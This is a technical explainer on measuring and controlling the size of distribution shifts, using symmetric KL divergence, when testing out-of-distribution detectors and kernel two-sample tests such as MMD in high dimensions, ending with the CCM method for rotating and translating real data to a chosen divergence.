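# Building distribution-shift tests of known size for out-of-distribution detectors in high dimensions

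## What an out-of-distribution detector is tested on, and how the size of a shift is measured

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a function that scores how much an input, or a batch of inputs, differs from a given set of original data. A machine-learning model's accuracy on the data used to build it is a poor guide to its behaviour on other kinds of data. For example, a classifier that can only choose among animals will label a photograph of a car as an animal. A detector is meant to raise an alarm in such cases. Engineers can run one on a deployed model's inputs, outputs, or activations, which are the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes at an internal layer. A detector used this way is called a monitor.

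Testing a detector takes two distributions: the original one, P0, and a shifted one, P1, which the detector should flag. Researchers have mostly made P1 in whatever way was convenient, such as adding a constant to the data, swapping two columns or bringing in a second dataset. In *Generating High-Dimensional Datastreams for Change Detection*, Carrera and Boracchi reviewed this practice in research on data streams whose distribution changes at some moment. Apart from one earlier study from their own group, they found no experiment that took account of the size of the injected change. Without knowing that size, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects a good detector or an easy shift, and they can't compare a result in 10 dimensions with one in 100. The solution is to measure the distance between P0 and P1 and hold it at a chosen value, but this is difficult when the data have many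 dimensions.

### Scoring one input and testing a batch

Most work on images treats inputs one at a time. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, defines a detector by a score S(x) and a threshold λ, and counts an input as out-of-distribution when S(x) is at least λ. Since the right threshold depends on the application, evaluators usually judge the score across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines this as the probability that a random shifted input scores higher than a random original input, with ties counting one half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. OpenOOD also reports the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the shifted inputs, which is closer to what an operator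 would experience.

The other task is to decide whether a whole batch comes from P0. Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, describe a common method. The detector gives each input a score, in their case the log density of the input under a model of the original data. It then compares a window of scores from past inputs, presumed to come from P0, with a window of recent scores, using a statistic such as Student's t. It raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold. In their experiments each window held 500 inputs, and they set the threshold so that the test would raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Detectors are then judged by their power at that false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the test reports a shift when one is present.

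The same shift can be hard to detect in one of these tasks and easy to detect in another. Suppose the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. No single-input detector can achieve an AUROC above about 0.53. But the best test on 1,000 inputs, with a 5% false-alarm rate and both distributions known, detects the shift about 94% of the time. The batch test does not identify which inputs are unusual, and for so small a shift that question hardly has an answer.

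Both figures depend on the detector as well as on how far P1 lies from P0, so neither measures that distance alone, and benchmark builders have had to rely on rough grades. Zhang and colleagues sort their out-of-distribution image sets into "near" and "far". When CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) is the original data, they sort by content, counting other pictures of objects as near and handwritten digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for this to work, so there they sort by how well existing detectors did. That is a reasonable way to describe difficulty, but it isn't an independent measure of the shift, because the grades are based on the results of the detectors under test.

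### Divergence, and its formula for Gaussians

The usual independent measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p0 and p1 for the two densities,

KL(P0, P1) = ∫ p0(x) log [ p0(x) / p1(x) ] dx.

The log ratio inside the integral is the evidence that an input x provides for P0 over P1. KL is the average of that evidence over inputs drawn from P0, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Changing the units of the data does not change KL. For independent components or independent inputs, the divergences add.

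KL divergence is not symmetric. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2, it is 0.32 nats from the narrow one to the wide one and 0.81 nats in the other direction, because the wide distribution produces values that are extremely improbable under the narrow one. Many test builders therefore use the symmetric KL divergence, sKL(P0, P1) = KL(P0, P1) + KL(P1, P0), which is about 1.13 nats here.

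For the sKL to be finite, each distribution must at least have nonzero probability wherever the other does. Graded tests therefore don't fit the strictest definition of "out-of-distribution", used by Zhang and colleagues, in which shifted inputs fall almost entirely where the original distribution has zero probability, as with a car among animals. Under that definition, the divergence from shifted to original data is infinite and an ideal detector makes no mistakes. A test with a shift of known, finite size uses overlapping distributions, so some inputs could have come from either and even an ideal detector makes mistakes.

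Gaussian distributions make the calculation easy. Give P0 the mean vector μ0 and covariance matrix Σ0, and P1 the mean μ1 and covariance Σ1, in d dimensions. Carrera and Boracchi use the closed form

sKL(P0, P1) = ½ [ tr(Σ1⁻¹Σ0) + tr(Σ0⁻¹Σ1) + (μ1 − μ0)ᵀ(Σ0⁻¹ + Σ1⁻¹)(μ1 − μ0) − 2d ],

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace terms register a change of covariance and the middle term a change of mean.

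If only the mean moves, both covariances equal some Σ, each trace is d, and the traces cancel against the −2d. What remains is

sKL(P0, P1) = (μ1 − μ0)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0) = Δ².

Here Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means. It scales distance by the covariance matrix, so a step in a direction where the data vary little counts for more than an equal step where they vary a lot. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations between the means. A mean shift of one standard deviation therefore has an sKL of 1, with half a nat from each direction of the KL divergence. Alippi and colleagues chose this value for their tests and described it as customary in change-detection experiments.

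Real data seldom look like one Gaussian. A more flexible model is the Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussian densities,

p(x) = λ1 N(x; μ1, Σ1) + … + λk N(x; μk, Σk),

with non-negative weights λ that add up to 1 (the subscripts here number the components of one mixture). A mixture can have several peaks or a long tail on one side. It is also positive everywhere, and Carrera and Boracchi rely on its sKL with any rotated and translated copy of itself being finite. The price is that there is no closed formula for that sKL, so they estimate it by simulation inside their method, Controlling Change Magnitude (CCM), which looks for a rotation and translation of real data with a chosen sKL. Estimating the divergence from samples alone, with no fitted density, gets harder as the dimension grows.

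### Why divergence has to do with difficulty

The Chernoff–Stein lemma, or Stein's lemma for short, is the reason for choosing KL over other distances between distributions. Suppose a tester has n independent inputs, all from P0 or all from P1, knows both densities, and can use any procedure that keeps the false-alarm rate below a fixed level. *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) states that the lowest achievable probability of missing the shift decays exponentially in n, at a rate equal to the KL divergence. Roughly, the miss probability falls like exp(−n · KL(P0, P1)), so a shift with twice the divergence needs half the data for the same miss probability.

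The exponential is only a rough approximation at realistic batch sizes. For a mean shift with an sKL of 1, the exponential alone predicts that a tester with ten inputs misses the shift 0.7% of the time, but the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses it 6.5% of the time. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (2024) gives the next term in the expansion, which grows with the square root of n and with the standard deviation of the log density ratio. Two shifts with the same KL can differ in that standard deviation, which makes one harder to detect than the other even for a tester who knows both distributions.

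Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive a bound on a test's power that holds at every sample size, using the fact that processing data cannot increase a divergence. A test reduces all n inputs to one yes-or-no answer, so the KL divergence between its answers under P0 and under P1 is at most the KL divergence between the two distributions of the whole batch, which is n times the single-input divergence. For one input, a divergence of half a nat and a 5% false-alarm rate, the bound limits power to about 50%. No detector can exceed this limit, but it is loose in the Gaussian case, where the best test reaches 26%.

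Alippi and colleagues use Stein's lemma to justify the sKL, arguing that when it is large, tests for a change from P0 to P1, or from P1 to P0, can be very powerful. This argument is slightly weaker than it looks, because the lemma concerns each KL separately, and the relevant one for a monitor that starts from P0 is KL(P0, P1). In the example of the two spreads, KL(P0, P1) was well under half of the sKL when P0 was the narrow Gaussian. If the mean shifts and the covariance stays the same, the two KLs are equal, so this objection does not apply. For other shifts, it is better to report both KLs.

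### One standard deviation in 128 dimensions

The simplest way to shift a dataset is to add one standard deviation to every component, but the size of that shift grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose the data has d independent components, each with variance 1, and the mean moves by a vector δ. The covariance is the identity matrix, so the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary length of δ, and the sKL is the squared length, δ1² + δ2² + … + δd². When every δi is 1, the sKL equals d, so the same offset has an sKL of 1 in one dimension and 128 in 128 dimensions.

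How much easier does this make the detector's job? The best possible score for telling P1 from P0 is the log of the density ratio, and for two Gaussians with a shared covariance, as *ROC curves for LDA classifiers* (2025) writes out, this is linear in x: (μ1 − μ0)ᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. On original inputs the score has a Gaussian distribution with variance Δ². On shifted inputs the variance is the same and the mean is higher by Δ². Subtract the score of a random original input from that of a random shifted one and the result is Gaussian with mean Δ² and variance 2Δ². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

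best AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The dimension d has dropped out. A mean shift with an sKL of 1 allows an AUROC of about 0.76, whether the data have one component or a thousand. At an sKL of 4 the ceiling is 0.92, and at one quarter it is 0.64.

For the one-standard-deviation offset, where the sKL does grow with the dimension, the formula gives these ceilings:

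| Independent components, each moved by one standard deviation | sKL | AUROC of the best single-input detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.841 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.977 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.99997 |
| 128 | 128 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

If detection improved with dimension in this series, the improvement would mostly reflect what the first two columns already show. Alippi and colleagues similarly attribute an earlier result, in which outliers became easier to find as dimensions were added, to the extra information about the change that every new component carried.

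Dividing the offset by √d keeps the sKL from growing with the number of components, d, when the components are independent, but it doesn't account for correlation. Suppose two components with unit variance have correlation ρ, and both move up by one standard deviation. The sKL is then 2/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.9 it is 1.05, because the components tend to rise together anyway and the second adds almost nothing. At ρ = −0.9 it is 20, because the two almost never rise together like this in the original data. Dividing the offset by √2 halves both values, so the second is still 19 times the first.

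Carrera and Boracchi measured the effect on Gaussian data with randomly generated means and covariances. They prepared 1,000 datasets of 20,000 vectors at each of eight dimensions from 1 to 128, and computed the exact sKL of three commonly used changes: the one-standard-deviation offset, the offset divided by √d, and a swap of two randomly chosen components. In all three cases, both the sKL and its spread rose steadily with dimension, so the same recipe could produce changes of quite different size in two datasets of the same high dimension.

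An experiment meant to isolate the effect of dimension has to hold the divergence constant, regardless of how shifts typically behave in practice. Shifts are sometimes larger in higher dimensions, because a richer input has more places for a change to show. Carrera and Boracchi point to the opposite case, in which the added components do not change and are independent of the ones that do. Divergences add over independent components and the new ones contribute zero, so the sKL stays the same, as when someone adds sensors that are unrelated to a fault.

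### What else a test has to fix

The magnitude of a shift is the hardest property to control, but knowing it is of little use alone. In a data stream, the experimenter also needs to know the shift's location, the moment when P1 replaces P0. If half of the "recent" window still holds original inputs, the window's average moves only half as far as intended. Carrera and Boracchi note that few real datasets have a known change point, and that researchers without one have resorted to judging the detector's output by eye, which is impractical in high dimensions. Injecting the change artificially makes its location known and lets the experimenter repeat the test as many times as a stable estimate of power requires.

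Sample size matters just as much, because a batch of n inputs has n times the divergence of one input. In similar power experiments, Alippi and colleagues compared windows of 500 inputs, while Carrera and Boracchi used windows of 50. Both targeted an sKL of 1 per input, so each window in the first experiment held ten times as much evidence of the shift. Power figures are nearly meaningless unless they are reported with the window length and false-alarm rate.

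A detector's AUROC also depends on the kind of shift, not just its size. The ceiling Φ(Δ/√2) applies to a detector tuned to the shift in question, but a real detector has to be ready before anyone knows what P1 will be. The resulting loss in AUROC is easy to calculate for linear scores. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) shows that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a single direction w in a network's activations, has an AUROC of Φ(s/√2) when the projected data are Gaussian. Here s is the difference of the two means along w divided by the standard deviation along w (for classes of unequal spread, the root of the average variance). It reaches its maximum, the Mahalanobis distance Δ, only when w points along Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0). Suppose the data are rescaled so that the covariance is the identity, and the mean shift has an sKL of 1.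 The AUROC is then 0.76 if the shift runs along w, 0.64 if it is at 60 degrees to w, and 0.50, which is chance, if it is at right angles to w.

A change in correlation can be harder to detect. If two components have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.447, flipping the sign of the correlation gives an sKL of 1 by the Gaussian formula, the same as a one-standard-deviation mean shift. Yet each component has the same distribution as before. So does the length of the vector, because the flip is equivalent to rotating the data by 90 degrees about the origin. Any detector that uses only single components or the length therefore scores 0.5. Alippi and colleagues point out more generally that checking components one by one, or taking norms, misses changes that affect only correlations.

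This flip is somewhat harder to detect than the mean shift, even for the best detector. The optimal score is minus the product of the two components, and its AUROC is (1 + 0.447)/2, or 0.72, against 0.76 for the mean shift. The sKL is the same and splits evenly in both cases, so asymmetry does not explain the gap. The gap arises because KL and AUROC summarise the same curve in different ways. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate z as the threshold varies. For the optimal detector, as *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) notes, the curve's slope at any point is the density ratio at that threshold. KL(P0, P1) is therefore minus the average of the log slope over all z between 0 and 1, while the AUROC is the area under the curve, so curves of different shape can have the same KL but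 different AUROCs.

Some shifts should not set off an alarm, however large they are. Zhang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where inputs come from classes not seen in training, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. In the more demanding version of their benchmark, a blurred photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution because the classifier should recognise the dog. The sKL does not distinguish between these kinds of shift and would give the blur a size like any other. Whether an alarm at that size is correct depends on what the monitor is for.

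## Mean shifts of constant divergence in tests of kernel methods

Kernel tests are general-purpose methods for deciding whether two batches of data come from the same distribution, without needing a model of the data. By 2014 they had a reputation for working well in high dimensions. Gábor Székely, who helped invent a closely related family of distance-based tests, described the power of one of them as "very good especially for high dimensions". Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argued in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that this reputation was undeserved and rested partly on simulations whose choice of shift nobody had justified.

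Their example is a pair of Gaussians with the same spherical covariance. P0 has its mean at the origin, and in one dimension P1 has its mean at 1. In d dimensions, the mean of P1 could be (1, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, …, 1). Arthur Gretton and colleagues had used (1, 1, …, 1) in one paper and found that power changed only slowly with dimension. In the appendix of another paper from the same year, they used (1, 0, …, 0), and power fell fast. With unit variances, the sKL grows with d for (1, 1, …, 1) and stays at 1 for (1, 0, …, 0), so only the second experiment tested how power changes with dimension at constant divergence.

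Reddi and colleagues proposed that simulations use "fair alternatives". In statistics, an alternative is a distribution that the test should distinguish from the original, and they call it fair if the KL divergence between P0 and P1 stays constant as the dimension grows. A mean shift of (1, 0, …, 0) is therefore fair, while (1, 1, …, 1) makes the problem artificially easy. They proposed using KL only to calibrate simulations, and did not suggest estimating it from data or using it as a test statistic.

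### MMD, the permutation test and the median rule

The test in question uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ. With x and x′ independent inputs from P0, and y and y′ from P1,

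MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

This is the average similarity within the two distributions minus the average similarity across them. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if P0 and P1 are identical, so with enough data the test can detect any shift. In practice the tester replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of inputs from the two batches.

The estimate is rarely exactly zero, even without a shift, so the tester needs a threshold, which the permutation test gets from the data. The tester computes MMD² for the two batches, then pools all the inputs, splits them at random into two new batches of the original sizes and computes MMD² again. Repeating this shuffle many times shows which values to expect when there is no shift. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the value that MMD² exceeds in 5% of the shuffles.

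Inputs all look dissimilar under the kernel if the bandwidth γ is tiny, and all look alike if it is huge. The median heuristic sets γ to the median distance between pairs of inputs in the pooled data. With d components of unit variance, the squared distance between two inputs averages about 2d, so the heuristic gives a bandwidth of order √d.

### What happened to power

Reddi and colleagues tried several shifts, each in a single component, as the dimension d grew, and set the bandwidth to d^α for a range of α. For Gaussians with means at the origin and at (1, 0, …, 0), they varied α from 0 to 1. Power fell with dimension at every bandwidth, and the median rule, which corresponds to α = ½, did best.

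They then shifted the mean of a product of Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians, and used the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖/γ) with γ = d^α for α from 0 to 2. Power again fell at every bandwidth, but γ = d and γ = d² beat the median rule. The median rule probably did worse because it uses Euclidean distances, which give a bandwidth of order √d, while their derivation for this kernel sums absolute differences over the components, and that sum grows as d.

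In the remaining MMD experiment, the two distributions had equal means, but one component had variance 4 under one distribution and 1 under the other, giving an sKL of about 1.13. Power fell for every α between 0 and 1.

### Why power falls

For two Gaussians with identity covariance and means a distance Δ apart, MMD² has an exact formula. The difference between two independent inputs is Gaussian with variance 2 in each component, so the average of the kernel is a product of d one-dimensional integrals. Putting the three averages together gives

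MMD² = 2 (1 + 4/γ²)^(−d/2) [1 − exp(−Δ²/(γ² + 4))].

The formula in Reddi and colleagues' paper is for a kernel with 2γ² in place of γ², which changes the constants but not the rates. If γ² = d, as the median rule sets it up to a constant, the factor in front of the bracket tends to 2e⁻², or about 0.27, and the bracket is close to Δ²/(d + 4), so MMD² is roughly 0.27 Δ²/d. For Δ = 1, MMD² is 0.026 in 10 dimensions, 0.0027 in 100 and 0.00027 in 1,000, while the sKL stays at 1. A fixed bandwidth makes MMD² far smaller in high dimensions. With γ = 1, it is about 4 × 10⁻³⁶ in 100 dimensions.

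This shrinkage can't fully explain the loss of power, because power depends on the size of MMD² relative to its noise. Reddi and colleagues offered the shrinkage as an insight into the loss, since a value near zero is harder to tell from zero. But multiplying the kernel by d stops MMD² from shrinking without changing the permutation test's results, because the shuffled values grow by the same factor. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) derives the ratio of MMD² to its noise for a faster version of the statistic that compares far fewer pairs. Once γ is at least of order √d, MMD² and the noise both scale as 1/γ², so the bandwidth cancels. For a fixed shift, the ratio then falls as 1/√d rather than 1/d.

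The square root comes from random variation in the summed squared noise. With a large bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel is nearly a constant minus ‖x − y‖²/γ², and MMD² becomes proportional to the squared distance between the two means. If each batch has n inputs, every component of the difference between the batch means has noise of variance 2/n. Over d components, the squared noise averages 2d/n, which the estimator can subtract. But it also varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(8d)/n. The shift contributes Δ², and components that haven't shifted add only noise. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore nΔ²/√(8d), so n must grow as √d to keep it constant.

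Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, extended the analysis to the full MMD. For spherical covariance and small shifts, its power is approximately

Φ( (nΔ²/√8 − z√d) / √(d + nΔ²) ),

where z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. Their proof needs a bandwidth well above the median rule's, but in their simulations the result held at the median rule too. (They call Δ² the KL divergence; it is the sKL, twice the KL.) For Δ = 1 and 100 inputs per batch, the formula gives a power of 91% in 100 dimensions, 31% in 1,000 and 10% in 10,000.

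It also shows how an experimenter could get any answer at all about high dimensions. The table starts from the same shift in 100 dimensions, again with 100 inputs per batch, and lets the sKL grow at different rates:

| sKL as the dimension grows | Power, d = 100 | d = 400 | d = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Proportional to √d (0.5, 1, 2) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
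| Proportional to d (0.5, 2, 8) | 0.54 | 0.94 | above 0.999 |

In the 2014 simulations of the faster statistic, with 50 inputs and an sKL proportional to √d, power stayed level from 40 to 200 dimensions, which supports the middle row.

A change of variance in one component is harder to detect than a mean shift. With γ² = d, the same kind of calculation gives an MMD² that shrinks as 1/d², while the noise shrinks only as 1/√d, so the batch size would have to grow as d^(3/2) for the test to keep its power.

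### Accurate estimates and weak tests

One argument for using MMD in high dimensions was that its estimation error is at most of order 1/√n for any dimension d, as Gretton and colleagues had proved. Reddi and colleagues accept this bound but argue that it does not imply high power. At Δ = 1 in 1,000 dimensions, an estimator that ignored the data and always returned zero would be wrong by only 0.00027, yet it would never detect a shift.

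They suspect that the mistake comes from a familiar problem in which the inference does hold. Estimating the mean of a Gaussian is harder than deciding whether that mean is zero, so anyone who can estimate it well can also test it. Estimating MMD is easier than testing whether it is zero, because the MMD itself shrinks along with the estimation error. They found the same thing in distance correlation, a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. Removing its bias made the estimates more accurate in high dimensions but did not improve the test's power.

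### Whether constant divergence is fair

Constant KL keeps the problem equally hard for a tester who knows P0 and P1. With Δ = 1 and 100 inputs per batch, a test that measures only along the true direction of the shift misses it about three times in 100 million, whether d is 1 or 10,000. A tester who doesn't know the direction has more directions to search as d grows, so the problem gets harder. A lower bound in Ramdas and colleagues' 2015 paper shows that this loss of power is unavoidable. For spherical Gaussians, no test can guarantee more power than the formula above gives against shifts of a given length in every direction. MMD attains this bound, as do specialised tests that can detect only differences in mean. A fall in power at constant KL therefore isn't enough to show that a detector is flawed. The detector's power should be compared with the best that any detector could achieve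 without knowing the direction.

Real shifts also tend to affect many components, so a constant-KL experiment doesn't forecast performance in use. When a room gets darker, every pixel of a camera changes, and if the extra pixels of a higher-resolution sensor provide independent evidence, the experiment will underestimate how detectable the change is.

Constant KL also doesn't determine how many components shift. For unit-variance Gaussians, the mean shifts (1, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, …, 1)/√d both have an sKL of 1, so both are fair. MMD has the same power against either, because it depends only on distances and the two shifts differ by a rotation. Another test checks every component separately and reports the largest difference, with its threshold corrected for the number of comparisons. In 1,000 dimensions, with 100 inputs per batch, this test detects the concentrated shift 99.9% of the time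 and the spread-out one about 7% of the time, while MMD detects each 31% of the time. A benchmark could therefore rank either test first at the same divergence, depending on how widely it spreads the shift.

Zhang and Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics*, shifted between 1 and 200 of 200 correlated components, using batches of 150 and 200 inputs, and made each component's shift smaller as more of them moved. MMD was weak when very few components moved and among the strongest tests when most did. Zhang and Feng warn that the total difficulty was not constant as the number of components changed. By the Gaussian formula, the sKL rises from 0.42 with one component to about 1.6 with 100, then drops to 0.33 with all 200. MMD did best near the low end of that range because it responds to the Euclidean length of the shift, whose square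 rose from 0.25 to 0.99. With correlated data, MMD's signal can therefore change even when the KL is held constant.

A natural reply to all this is to learn the kernel, or the direction, from the data. Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, tried both with 250 inputs per batch. Their mean shift falls off steeply from the first component to the next, so its sKL is about 0.49 in every dimension they used. Power at a 5% false-alarm rate was:

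| Test | d = 60 | d = 200 | d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with the median rule | 0.912 | 0.608 | 0.342 |
| MMD with a kernel learned by a deep network | 0.380 | 0.192 | 0.118 |
| Hu and Lin's learned projection | 0.910 | 0.832 | 0.676 |

The learned kernel did worse than the fixed one, probably in part because some of the data must be set aside to train it. Hu and Lin's test also sets aside half the data, but it searches for a few informative directions and can favour those that involve few components. For a change of variance, the power of the median-rule MMD test dropped from 0.958 in 60 dimensions to 0.068 in 500, while that of their test stayed above 0.99. These results don't contradict the 2015 lower bound, which concerns the worst direction. Both shifts were concentrated in the first few components, where a preference for sparse directions helps. It would not help with a shift of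 the same sKL spread evenly across all components.

Combining several fixed kernels also helps. In *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), which uses the fair-alternative design, every test lost power as the dimension grew, but tests with multiple kernels lost it much more slowly than those with one. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) builds its statistic from a generative model instead, but still notes that power against fair alternatives can fall with dimension.

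Changes of shape are even harder for MMD to detect. When Zhang and Feng gave some components heavier tails while preserving their means and variances, MMD raised alarms at close to its false-alarm rate however many components changed. They cite earlier theory by Zhu and Shao that explains this result by showing that, in high dimensions, the common kernel tests can respond mainly to the means and variances of single components. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows that the kinds of difference such a test can detect depend on how fast the sample size grows relative to the dimension. Alippi and colleagues found that monitoring the log-likelihood also loses power at constant divergence.

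## Moving and rotating real data to a chosen divergence with a Gaussian mixture

The mean shifts in the kernel experiments had a known sKL because the experimenters chose both distributions. For a real dataset, nobody knows P0, so there is no formula for the size of a shift. Controlling Change Magnitude (CCM) fits a Gaussian mixture to the data and uses it to calculate how far to move the data. Alippi, Boracchi and Carrera (2016) gave the first full description of the method in *CCM*, and Carrera and Boracchi revised and extended it a year later.

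CCM uses the mixture only to measure the shift. Every input in the finished test is a real sample, either unchanged or rotated and translated by CCM, so the test keeps any skewness, clusters and long tails in the real data.

### The shift and its parameters

CCM defines the shifted density by

p1(x) = p0(Qx + v),

where v is a vector and Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity. To draw an input from P1, the builder takes a real sample s and computes x = Qᵀ(s − v). This needs no knowledge of p0, and no stretching takes place, so the density at s carries over to x unchanged.

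Several common shifts are special cases. Adding an offset corresponds to Q = I, and swapping two components corresponds to a permutation matrix Q with v = 0. If P0 is a single Gaussian, then P1 is a Gaussian with mean Qᵀ(μ0 − v) and covariance QᵀΣ0Q, and the closed-form formula for the sKL applies.

A rotation in d dimensions turns up to d/2 mutually perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. CCM stores these angles in a vector θ and builds a matrix T(θ) with 2 × 2 blocks along its diagonal:

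R(θi) = [ cos θi, −sin θi ; sin θi, cos θi ].

If d is odd, a single 1 fills the last place on the diagonal. T(θ) turns the planes that the coordinate axes span. To turn other planes, CCM uses

Q = P T(θ) Pᵀ,

where P is a random orthogonal matrix. It writes the translation as v = ρu, with u a vector of length 1 and ρ the distance. The search for the right shift changes only the angles and ρ, and leaves the planes and the direction u alone.

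All rotations are about the origin, so their effect depends on where the data is. Rotating a cloud of points with unit variance and mean (10, 0) by 10 degrees moves its mean by 1.74, which gives an sKL of about 3 even if the cloud is perfectly round. Carrera and Boracchi first subtract the mean from each component and divide by its standard deviation to avoid numerical problems. This also prevents a rotation from acting mostly as a translation.

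### How far a rotation can go

A two-dimensional Gaussian shows why CCM needs a translation as well. Let the mean be at the origin, and let the two components be independent with variances a and b. After a rotation by θ, both trace terms in the Gaussian formula equal 2cos²θ + sin²θ (a/b + b/a), and there is no change of mean. Therefore

sKL = sin²θ (a − b)² / (ab).

With variances 4 and 1, the fraction is 9/4. The sKL reaches 1 when sin θ = 2/3, at about 41.8 degrees, and peaks at 2.25 at 90 degrees, so no rotation of this distribution can produce an sKL of 3. Beyond 90 degrees the sKL falls because the long axis of the ellipse returns toward its original line.

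The largest sKL a rotation can produce depends on how elongated the data are. If the variances are equal, rotation has no effect. A rotation can reach an sKL of 1 only if the larger variance is at least 2.62 times the smaller. Two components with a correlation of 0.447 have this ratio of variances along their diagonals, which is why flipping the sign of the correlation gave an sKL of 1.

A translation has no such ceiling, since moving the data far enough produces any sKL.

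### The search, step by step

Given a dataset, a target magnitude κ and a tolerance ε, CCM works as follows.

1. It fits a Gaussian mixture by expectation-maximisation. This algorithm alternates between computing how probable it is that each sample belongs to each component and re-estimating the weights, means and covariances from those probabilities. To choose the number of components k, the builder uses five-fold cross-validation: fit on four fifths of the data, compute the average log-likelihood on the remaining fifth, rotate through the fifths, and compare values of k.
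2. It draws each rotation angle uniformly between −90 and 90 degrees, and draws a random unit vector u. For the planes, it fills a d × d matrix with random Gaussian numbers and takes P from the matrix's QR decomposition, which factors it into an orthogonal matrix and a triangular one.
3. It sets ρ to 1 and computes the sKL between the mixture and its rotated and translated copy. If the result is not above κ, it doubles ρ and tries again.
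4. It shrinks the angles and ρ together by bisection. At each step it tries the midpoint between the largest setting known to give too little divergence (at first, no shift) and the smallest known to give too much. It stops when the sKL is within ε of κ.
5. It draws real samples at random for the part of the stream before the shift. For the part after it, it draws other real samples and transforms each into Qᵀ(s − v).

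To make another stream from the same dataset, CCM keeps the mixture and repeats the other steps with new random planes, angles and direction. The 2016 version also redraws these at every doubling, while the 2017 version draws them once.

Take the Gaussian with variances 4 and 1 again, with a target of 3 and a tolerance of 0.01. Suppose that the random draws give an angle of 60 degrees and a translation along the first axis, where the variance is 4. With ρ = 1 the sKL is 2.22, which is too small. With ρ = 2 it is 3.81, so the doubling stops and bisection begins:

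| Bisection step | Angle (degrees) | ρ | sKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 1.000 | 0.906 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 1.500 | 2.109 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 1.750 | 2.905 |
| 4 | 56.3 | 1.875 | 3.346 |
| 5 | 54.4 | 1.813 | 3.122 |
| 6 | 53.4 | 1.781 | 3.012 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 1.766 | 2.958 |
| 8 | 53.2 | 1.773 | 2.985 |
| 9 | 53.3 | 1.777 | 2.999 |

In the appendix of their 2015 paper, Alippi and colleagues used an earlier form of this procedure that sets the rotation first. It tries smaller and smaller angles until the sKL of the rotation alone drops below the target, then lengthens the translation to make up the difference. For a Gaussian, the length is the positive solution of a quadratic equation, so no search is needed to find it. In the example, the 60-degree rotation contributes 1.69 and the translation contributes 0.53ρ², so ρ = 1.57 gives a total of 3.

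### The mix of rotation and translation

CCM fixes the total sKL, but the random draws determine how much of it comes from rotation and how much from translation. Translation contributed 52% of the final sKL in the example above, but it usually contributes very little in high dimensions.

For small shifts, the contributions of the translation and the rotation to the sKL both shrink as the square of the fraction found by bisection, so their ratio stays roughly the same as in the initial draw. The rotation adds up contributions from d/2 planes, while the translation has only one direction and starts with length 1. For a Gaussian with 100 independent components, half with variance 4 and half with variance 1, the small-angle version of the rotation formula implies that the translation supplies only about 1% of the sKL.

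An experiment that uses CCM at several dimensions can therefore change the kind of shift along with the dimension. This matters when the detectors are sensitive to different kinds of shift. A kernel test that responds mainly to differences in mean would detect almost nothing in the 100-dimensional shift, even with an sKL of 1. To keep the mix of rotation and translation fixed, one could search for a rotation that gives half the target sKL, then lengthen a translation until the total reaches κ. This only works if the data are elongated enough for a rotation to reach half the target.

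Capping the angles at 90 degrees also limits the shifts a little. For example, CCM can't turn two-dimensional data upside down. This makes no difference for a single centred Gaussian, which looks the same upside down, but it does for lopsided data.

### Estimating the sKL of two mixtures

CCM estimates the sKL between the fitted Gaussian mixture, p0, and its shifted copy, p1, by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws n artificial samples from each mixture, averages log p0(x) − log p1(x) over the samples from p0 and log p1(x) − log p0(x) over the samples from p1, and adds the two averages. These artificial samples never enter the test data.

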